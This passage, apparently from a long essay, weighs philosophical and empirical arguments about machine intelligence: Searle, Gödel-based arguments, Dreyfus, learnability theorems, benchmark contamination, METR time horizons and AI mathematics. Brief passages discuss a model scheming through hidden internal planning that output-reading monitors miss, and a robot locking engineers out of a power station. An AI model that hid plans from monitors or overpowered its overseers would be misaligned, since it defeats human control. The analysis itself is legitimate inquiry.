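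*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied models that work through several steps in their internal numbers without writing them down. It found that these numbers encode meaningful steps, and that changing the numbers can steer the reasoning on school mathematics and other questions. The largest model had 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the leading models.

### Which claims need understanding

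These experiments test whether a system has an internal record of its situation and can use it in new cases, much as a teacher checks a pupil's understanding by changing the numbers in a problem. Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, passes this test for one game. Searle says machines lack something different, so he could accept every result and still say that the model understands nothing.

If "intelligent" requires understanding in Searle's sense, his argument counts against the first of the four claims, that a machine can be intelligent. But he allows that a machine without understanding could behave exactly like a person, so his argument does not count against the claim if "intelligent" means able to bring about chosen outcomes. The second claim, that machines can become better at this than people, is only about results.

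The third claim, that such machines could overpower people, depends on their having the kind of understanding the experiments test for. People resisting a machine would keep putting it in unfamiliar situations. A machine that relied on shortcuts would fail in them, as BERT did when researchers changed the questions, and its opponents could learn to cause such failures. A machine with an accurate internal record of what its opponents could do would be much harder to beat, whether or not it understood anything in Searle's sense.

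The fourth claim, that the machines would overpower people, requires something to direct a machine's actions towards an outcome, but the machine doesn't have to know what the outcome means. Searle says his robot is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". If that program made the robot lock engineers out of a power station, they would be locked out whether or not the robot understood what it was doing.

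Whether a system understands is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who reject Searle's way of linking the two can hold that a program might understand without being conscious. A robot might also be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. Consciousness would matter a great deal to whether switching a machine off could wrong it, but would not by itself make the machine better at preventing people from doing so.

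Hidden planning bears more directly on the danger. Hanna and Ameisen warn that it could let a model scheme without alerting monitors. A monitor that reads only what a model writes would miss a plan that exists only in its internal numbers. Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is much simpler than plotting against someone, but among the models they tested, larger ones were better at this kind of planning.

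## Arguments that no machine can match human intelligence

Searle accepted that a machine without understanding might still behave exactly like a person. Other critics deny that any machine could do even this, and some claim to have a mathematical proof.

A sceptic might claim that no program could do what people do, that one could but would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, or that a fast enough program exists but no machine could learn it from a realistic amount of data. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known sceptical arguments along these lines and found that a surprising number are about learning, including some that sound like claims about every possible program.

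### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The theorem applies to any system that includes simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that the system never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the statement, which makes the statement true.

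Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to computers. A machine has a limited number of basic operations and built-in assumptions, so someone with enough paper could write them down as rules and axioms. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are then the theorems of a formal system. If that system is consistent, there is a true statement that the machine can't produce, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Engineers can add the missing statement, but that gives them a new machine with a new missing statement. If they add a rule that generates such statements forever, Gödel's method still yields one that the rule leaves out.

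But Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if Lucas were a machine, he couldn't prove his own consistency, which he would need to do to show that he isn't one. Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. That describes sensible people fairly well, but they may still have missed a contradiction.

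The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes two other replies. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that people would have to know their own mind's program in detail to construct the missing statement for it, and the program may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

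The physicist Roger Penrose produced a new version in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system made of F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel statement is true. But the larger system can't prove that statement, and by assumption it captures my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so I can't be F. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest point is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians have been wrong collectively. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one refuted it for 11 years. Penrose answered that only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true counts, but McDermott complained that he never made clear what that meant.

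In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that minds are not machines. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

The theorem also doesn't apply well to language models, because their output isn't limited to what they can prove. Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine must choose statements either at random, which isn't intelligent, or by a rule, to which Gödel's method applies. But language models sometimes assert falsehoods, so they aren't consistent systems, as the theorem requires.

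Even if Lucas was right, machines could still become more capable than people in the ways that matter for control. He accepted that a machine might outdo human minds "in nearly all respects", and called the question it cannot answer niggling, even trivial. He also allowed that engineers might build a machine complicated enough to begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then have refused to call it a machine.

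### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on skill rather than logic. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people get through the day mostly by know-how they can't put into words. In an example he later used with his brother Stuart, a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor specified, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine, usually without thinking about it.

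AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to lists of facts. Dreyfus argued that no list could be long enough, because it takes judgement to see which facts and rules matter in a situation. A rule for making that judgement would itself take judgement to apply, which leads to a regress like the one Ryle described. People avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people, so some things simply strike them as relevant. Jerry Fodor later worried that working out which of one's beliefs bear on a situation might take impossibly long. Guerzhoy classes this as a conjecture about what may be intractable, since Fodor didn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly.

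Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. His argument is much weaker when applied to computers in general, because training can give a neural network know-how that nobody has written down. In the 1992 edition of the book, he argued that a network that learns from examples would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a similar body, one that could move and get hurt.

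He may be right about that, but a machine that generalises differently from people doesn't have to generalise worse. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes the stronger claim that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that machines can never acquire it, because suitable training data could never become available. It's hard to see why it couldn't, since a robot that reaches for a cup and knocks it over produces data of this kind.

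### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to have proved that nobody could find one by training on examples of human behaviour, because doing so would take an astronomical amount of computation.

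The argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as they like of how people respond to situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but if a situation takes *n* bits to describe, the margin must stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*.

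The proof links this task to a puzzle about strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is told that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must work out which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can do this reliably. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Ingenia could train it on some of the strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. The method would then solve the puzzle efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out, so it can't exist.

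A problem has no efficient solution if the work needed to solve it grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. If each extra bit doubles the work, a 10-bit problem takes about a thousand steps and a 100-bit problem takes about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

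The proof goes wrong when Ingenia moves from human behaviour to bit strings. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia only set out to learn from human behaviour, while the proof requires a method that works on data from *any* source a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources can't be learned, such as those that scramble their output with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that if human behaviour were replaced with the task of telling dark images from light ones, the same mathematics would "prove" that machines can't learn something they learn easily.

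A defender of the theorem might say that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, even a scrambling one, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that the written working could make the procedure much easier to learn, and that a learner could also find the computer code for it. He concludes only that the theorem leaves open whether learning human behaviour is feasible. Like most results of this kind, the theorem also depends on an assumption that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved, roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

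Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem allows this in trivially simple situations and rules it out only as situations become more complicated. But a conversation of several thousand words is not trivially simple, and people never face unlimited complexity.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from the history of life. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing anything with human-level language is intractable, either the unproved assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no process could feasibly produce human-level intelligence. It is less effective against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution produced people without such examples.

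### Complex systems and ergodicity

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that programmers have no explicit mathematical model of human dialogue to start from, and that machine learning can't supply one. They extended the argument to general intelligence in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in reply to critics in October 2026.

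Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. The parts of a complex system, in their sense, depend on one another. The system evolves, its behaviour varies with context, and even the range of states it can be in can change. Mathematics, they argue, can model such systems only partially and approximately. Since computers can only run mathematical models, no computer can reproduce what the system does. Faster hardware wouldn't help, because there would still be no adequate model to run. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best that a machine could do to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

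The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one person who rolls it a million times gets about the same average, 3.5, as a million people who roll it once each.

As an example of a non-ergodic process, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is equivalent to √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

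A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average, so it is a very poor guide to any one player's prospects.

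Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on its training examples, and developers hope that its error on later cases will be low too. Statistical theory supports that hope if the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, so that each kind of case stays as common as before. But Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later conditions will always differ from those in the training data, and excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about future performance. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

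The gamble explains the term well, but it doesn't show that learning fails. A few lines of code can simulate the game exactly, and a player who records the results will soon work out the odds and see that most people lose. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems.

A process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Across many such runs, half of all tosses are heads, but the share of heads in any single run settles at 90% or 10%. The process is therefore non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, although ten tosses are nearly always enough to tell which coin it is. Every learner, including people, would fail only if the world had no patterns, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

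### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Defenders of neural networks reply with a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. They showed that even a very simple network, if it is large enough, can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person has experienced to what they do next, some network can come very close to it.

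Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find this network. They add that it covers only a bounded range of inputs, whereas the real world is open and shifting, and that it assumes a stable function for the network to match. Whether the function is stable depends on what counts as the input. A woman's answer to "How are you?" changes from day to day, but the rule that maps everything she has experienced to her answer can stay the same. Legg and Hutter describe agents this way. Learning a rule with such an enormous input is still a problem.

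Another reply is based on physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't simulate every such system perfectly. A brain is a finite physical system, so if he is right, such a computer could simulate one, and the simulated brain would respond as the real one does.

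Landgrebe and Smith object first that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, they argue that a simulation would need the equations that govern the brain and the exact starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles. It would also have to include the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any way to measure it. Finally, they say, even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

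Measuring the starting state of every particle in a brain would produce enough data to fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives, even at one byte per particle, which is far too little for a quantum state. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle for the foreseeable future, but it doesn't show that a machine needs anything so exact. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence requires the whole system to work, because intoxication and mental illness disrupt thought. But those examples show only that some changes to the brain matter, since its particles move constantly without stopping people from thinking.

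In their final objection, they expect too much of the simulation. It would only have to respond to the world as well as the original person does, not predict it, and that person can't predict it either.

If Deutsch is right, no law of physics prevents a machine from matching a person, though that doesn't mean anyone could build one. Landgrebe and Smith say their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. So they use "impossible" to mean that nobody will ever obtain the necessary models, which is a prediction about what scientists and engineers can achieve.

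### From no guarantee to never

At most, the point about changing conditions shows that a trained model isn't guaranteed to succeed. Someone who learned to drive in Madrid isn't guaranteed to cope in Oslo in January, though many people do. To show that the model must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that too little carries over from old conditions to new ones. But a great deal does, including arithmetic, the laws of physics and most of English grammar.

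The formal argument also describes a model that developers train once and then release into a changed world. But developers can retrain it, and an agent can take account of what happens as it works, as GPT-6 Astra did when it learned the controls of unfamiliar games. The objection is stronger against systems that can't store long-term memories, because they would fall steadily further behind, as would a person who stopped forming memories at twenty. GPT-5 couldn't store such memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

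Brains face the same problem as machines. A person has only a few decades of experience in a world that keeps changing, and human brains evolved for conditions that have mostly gone. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. People often manage this, but a driver who hits black ice for the first time may well brake hard and make the skid worse.

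But Landgrebe and Smith themselves hold that the brain is a physical object. If it copes with new conditions after limited experience, then non-ergodicity doesn't stop a physical object from doing so. They can reply that the brain copes through processes that no mathematics can capture, but then their argument depends entirely on that premise, and ergodicity adds nothing. The best evidence for the premise is that scientists have never produced a complete model of an organism, or even of the weather. This is a good reason to doubt that they will do so soon, but it isn't enough to show that they never will.

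A machine may not need a model of the brain to match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith write about capturing the total behaviour of a brain, but AGI depends only on which tasks a machine can do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. A machine that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer has matched the lawyer at that task, even if it can't predict what the lawyer will say in conversation. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues has the same gap, because it requires Ingenia's program to imitate human responses and doesn't count better responses as success.

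Landgrebe and Smith could say that some tasks, such as negotiation, consist of dealing with people, and that a partial model of people isn't enough for those. But human negotiators also have only partial models of each other, and one can still get the better deal.

### A concession and a prediction

Much of the October 2026 essay is about faults in benchmarks, such as test questions that leaked into training data. Landgrebe and Smith say these faults do not prove their thesis. The thesis covers every machine anyone will ever build, while a faulty test only fails to establish that a particular model has a particular ability. They also acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to resist such leaks.

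They do predict, though, that if testers use non-ergodic data, keep it out of training and constantly renew it, their results will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model handles.

Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has already failed. By the estimate Block cites, English has so many possible sentences that nearly every long message typed to a chatbot was absent from its training, and chatbots routinely answer such messages. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that is new in kind. The mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 count against that version too, but mathematics is a poor test of it because the rules of arithmetic stay fixed while someone works on a proof.

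A better test would be to have a machine run a business for a year, or negotiate repeatedly with people who learn from its earlier moves. Landgrebe and Smith would need to say in advance how much the conditions must differ from the training data, and how well a machine would have to do to prove them wrong. Repeated failures would support their thesis only for the machines tested, while one machine that kept succeeding across the full range of human tasks would refute it.

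## What test scores and solved problems show about current systems

Some researchers think machines already match human intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in *Nature* in February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from the usual definition of AGI and look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection, since everyone makes mistakes and no one knows everything.

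Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that the leading language models had reached the first two.

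For conversation, Johnson cites a 2025 study in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged real people to be. A machine that outscores people on this test has probably learned what interrogators look for, which isn't quite the same as conversing as well as a person.

Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour, the step that Maudlin criticised, and reject several extra requirements. They accept that language models don't set their own goals, but argue that an Oracle of Delphi that spoke only when asked but answered accurately would still be intelligent. They also say a body is unnecessary, because people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They don't think it matters that models need far more examples than children, because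 a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a year.

In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story complained that the definition shifts. If AGI means doing almost everything a human mind does, and some of that involves controlling a body, then the alien on the radio may be intelligent without having AGI. The complaint is fair, though Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by limiting it to tasks that need no body, which would narrow their claim. Another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that Hawking had a body and set his own goals. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to a different shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and film robots. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

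In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence, and that to establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour it could not fully explain.

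No physical machine could meet that standard, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail it too, but nobody would conclude that they had stopped being intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains less than it seems to. Li and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained Othello-GPT, but still needed experiments to discover that it represented the state of the board internally.

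Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls the argument in *Nature* circular, because engineers use the same tests to build a model and to evaluate it. Like Maudlin, he distrusts output that engineers designed to look like the product of thought. Salvaggio would say a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. But he makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or doesn't.

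The charge of circularity is strong when an answer only has to look right to a reader, but much weaker when a test can expose a wrong answer that looks right, as running a faulty program can. Even then, a model can pass because it has seen the answer before.

### How a benchmark can mislead

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each is based on a real fault that programmers had reported and fixed in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

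OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting these scores. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a new function called "get_annotation", but the problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs to faults that the description didn't mention.

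That makes 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models' scores had little room left to rise legitimately.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The solution to one of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had one. This is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification code, recited details of the problem and the official repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

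So bad tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, and a score of 80% doesn't show how large either effect was. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models at first scored only about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old one, though they acknowledge that the new problems are also harder. They cite a review of 55 studies that concluded no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

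Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing any answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high.

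### The Tower of Hanoi

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using puzzles that they can make harder at will. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on several, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed. No disk may rest on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves.

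The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Critics suspected that the models had run out of space to write down so many moves, but according to the paper, they went wrong much too early for that to be the cause. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at about move 40.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a problem can have a long solution without being hard. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one is easy to work out. The paper reports that when several models were asked for a short program to print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct.

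A low error rate is enough to cause a collapse. The table assumes that a player gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This imaginary player almost never finishes the ten-disk puzzle, despite understanding it as well as the three-disk one. The experiment therefore shows that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long sequences, which is a serious weakness in an agent working alone. It doesn't show that their reasoning was an illusion. The rebuttal doesn't prove that they reasoned well either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students and the models had surely seen programs that solve it.

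### How long a task a model can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

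In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, and said it had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on a new set of harder tasks, the doubling time was down to about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

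Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed criticism, which concerns the older tasks. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that it had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid the testers by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. Many were unfamiliar with the kind of work they were given. When METR timed its own engineers on problems in its own code, they were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. Witkin also found that around a third of the main groups of tasks had public solutions, so contamination is a risk here too.

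Defenders reply that the trend matters more than the exact number of hours. If every estimate of how long people take were ten times too long, the true horizon would be a tenth as long, but at the current pace models would make up the difference in about a year. Witkin answers that the error may not be the same for every task. Suppose the times are right for one-minute tasks, but an expert could do the "ten-hour" tasks in one hour. Models that seemed to progress from one minute to ten hours, a little over nine doublings, would then have reached only one hour, about six doublings. Each doubling would have taken about 50% longer than it seemed.

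Records of real work suggest that the horizon does exaggerate what models can do on the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which is about what we would expect if experts work ten times as fast as METR's testers. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so the match may be partly luck. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

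The results look much worse at the stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine. He argues that the gap between real work and the forecasts based on METR's graph is growing. He has good evidence that people overestimate what they can safely leave to these agents, but his evidence also shows that they are improving. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October.

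METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills are harder to train than programming, because no computer can check whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

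### Problems with no answer key

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot have been leaked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers cover 372 of these problems, 63% of them with full solutions and another 27% with solutions to special cases. 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs and had to repair 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

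The model still produced nothing fit to publish on more than nine in ten of the problems, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't release data on which ones these were. A company that reports only its successes can make a model look more capable than it is. A better measure is how many problems on a list of important ones have been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year.

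Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that the machines did not succeed mostly by searching through huge numbers of cases for counterexamples, which takes more computing time than insight.

A Lean proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing if someone has mistranslated the problem into Lean. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where agents have made this mistake. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who checked the Riemann proof looked for this mistake by certifying the statement as well as the proof. They also ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the files,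 so that any malicious code in the originals could not interfere.

### How much people contributed

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he thought of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. A 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov had settled a related question with a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

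Alpöge works for Anthropic, so readers might expect him to exaggerate Claude's part. But he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". If that's true, he can't have supplied those steps himself.

People did less in some of the other cases. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October results mostly needed a single prompt and an average of about three hours' computing for each solution. In November a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson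 wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

People still chose the problems and wrote the mathematics that the models learned from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative", though someone who thinks models only recombine what they have read could take the reuse as confirmation. Sauer also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. If reusing a known technique somewhere unexpected counts as originality in a person, it is hard to see why it shouldn't in a machine.

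A model might also have picked up an unpublished idea. After OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that it might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A leak might explain one result, but hardly dozens of solutions across most of mathematics.

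### The superhuman tier

In mathematics, these results reach the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues described in February. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person who had done this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the field's highest honour. The full proof of the hypothesis came six weeks later.

Some mathematicians would judge a machine's proof by whether it is good for mathematics, which is a separate question from whether the machine was able to find it. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter warning that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The Riemann proof at first seemed to be an example, because nobody could read its 17 million lines of code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill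 Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut it to 76,000 lines and that Fields medallists are starting to understand it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them.

The tier requires scientific breakthroughs, though, and most sciences can't be done by proof alone. Defector points out that physicists need experiments to choose between theories that are all consistent. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This shows that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to physics. It isn't evidence that the model is worse than people, because every human physicist has failed at this too.

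Mathematics also suits machines because failed attempts do little harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean can identify the proof that works. A 1% success rate would be useless for a surgeon or a negotiator, who can't try 500 times and keep the best result.

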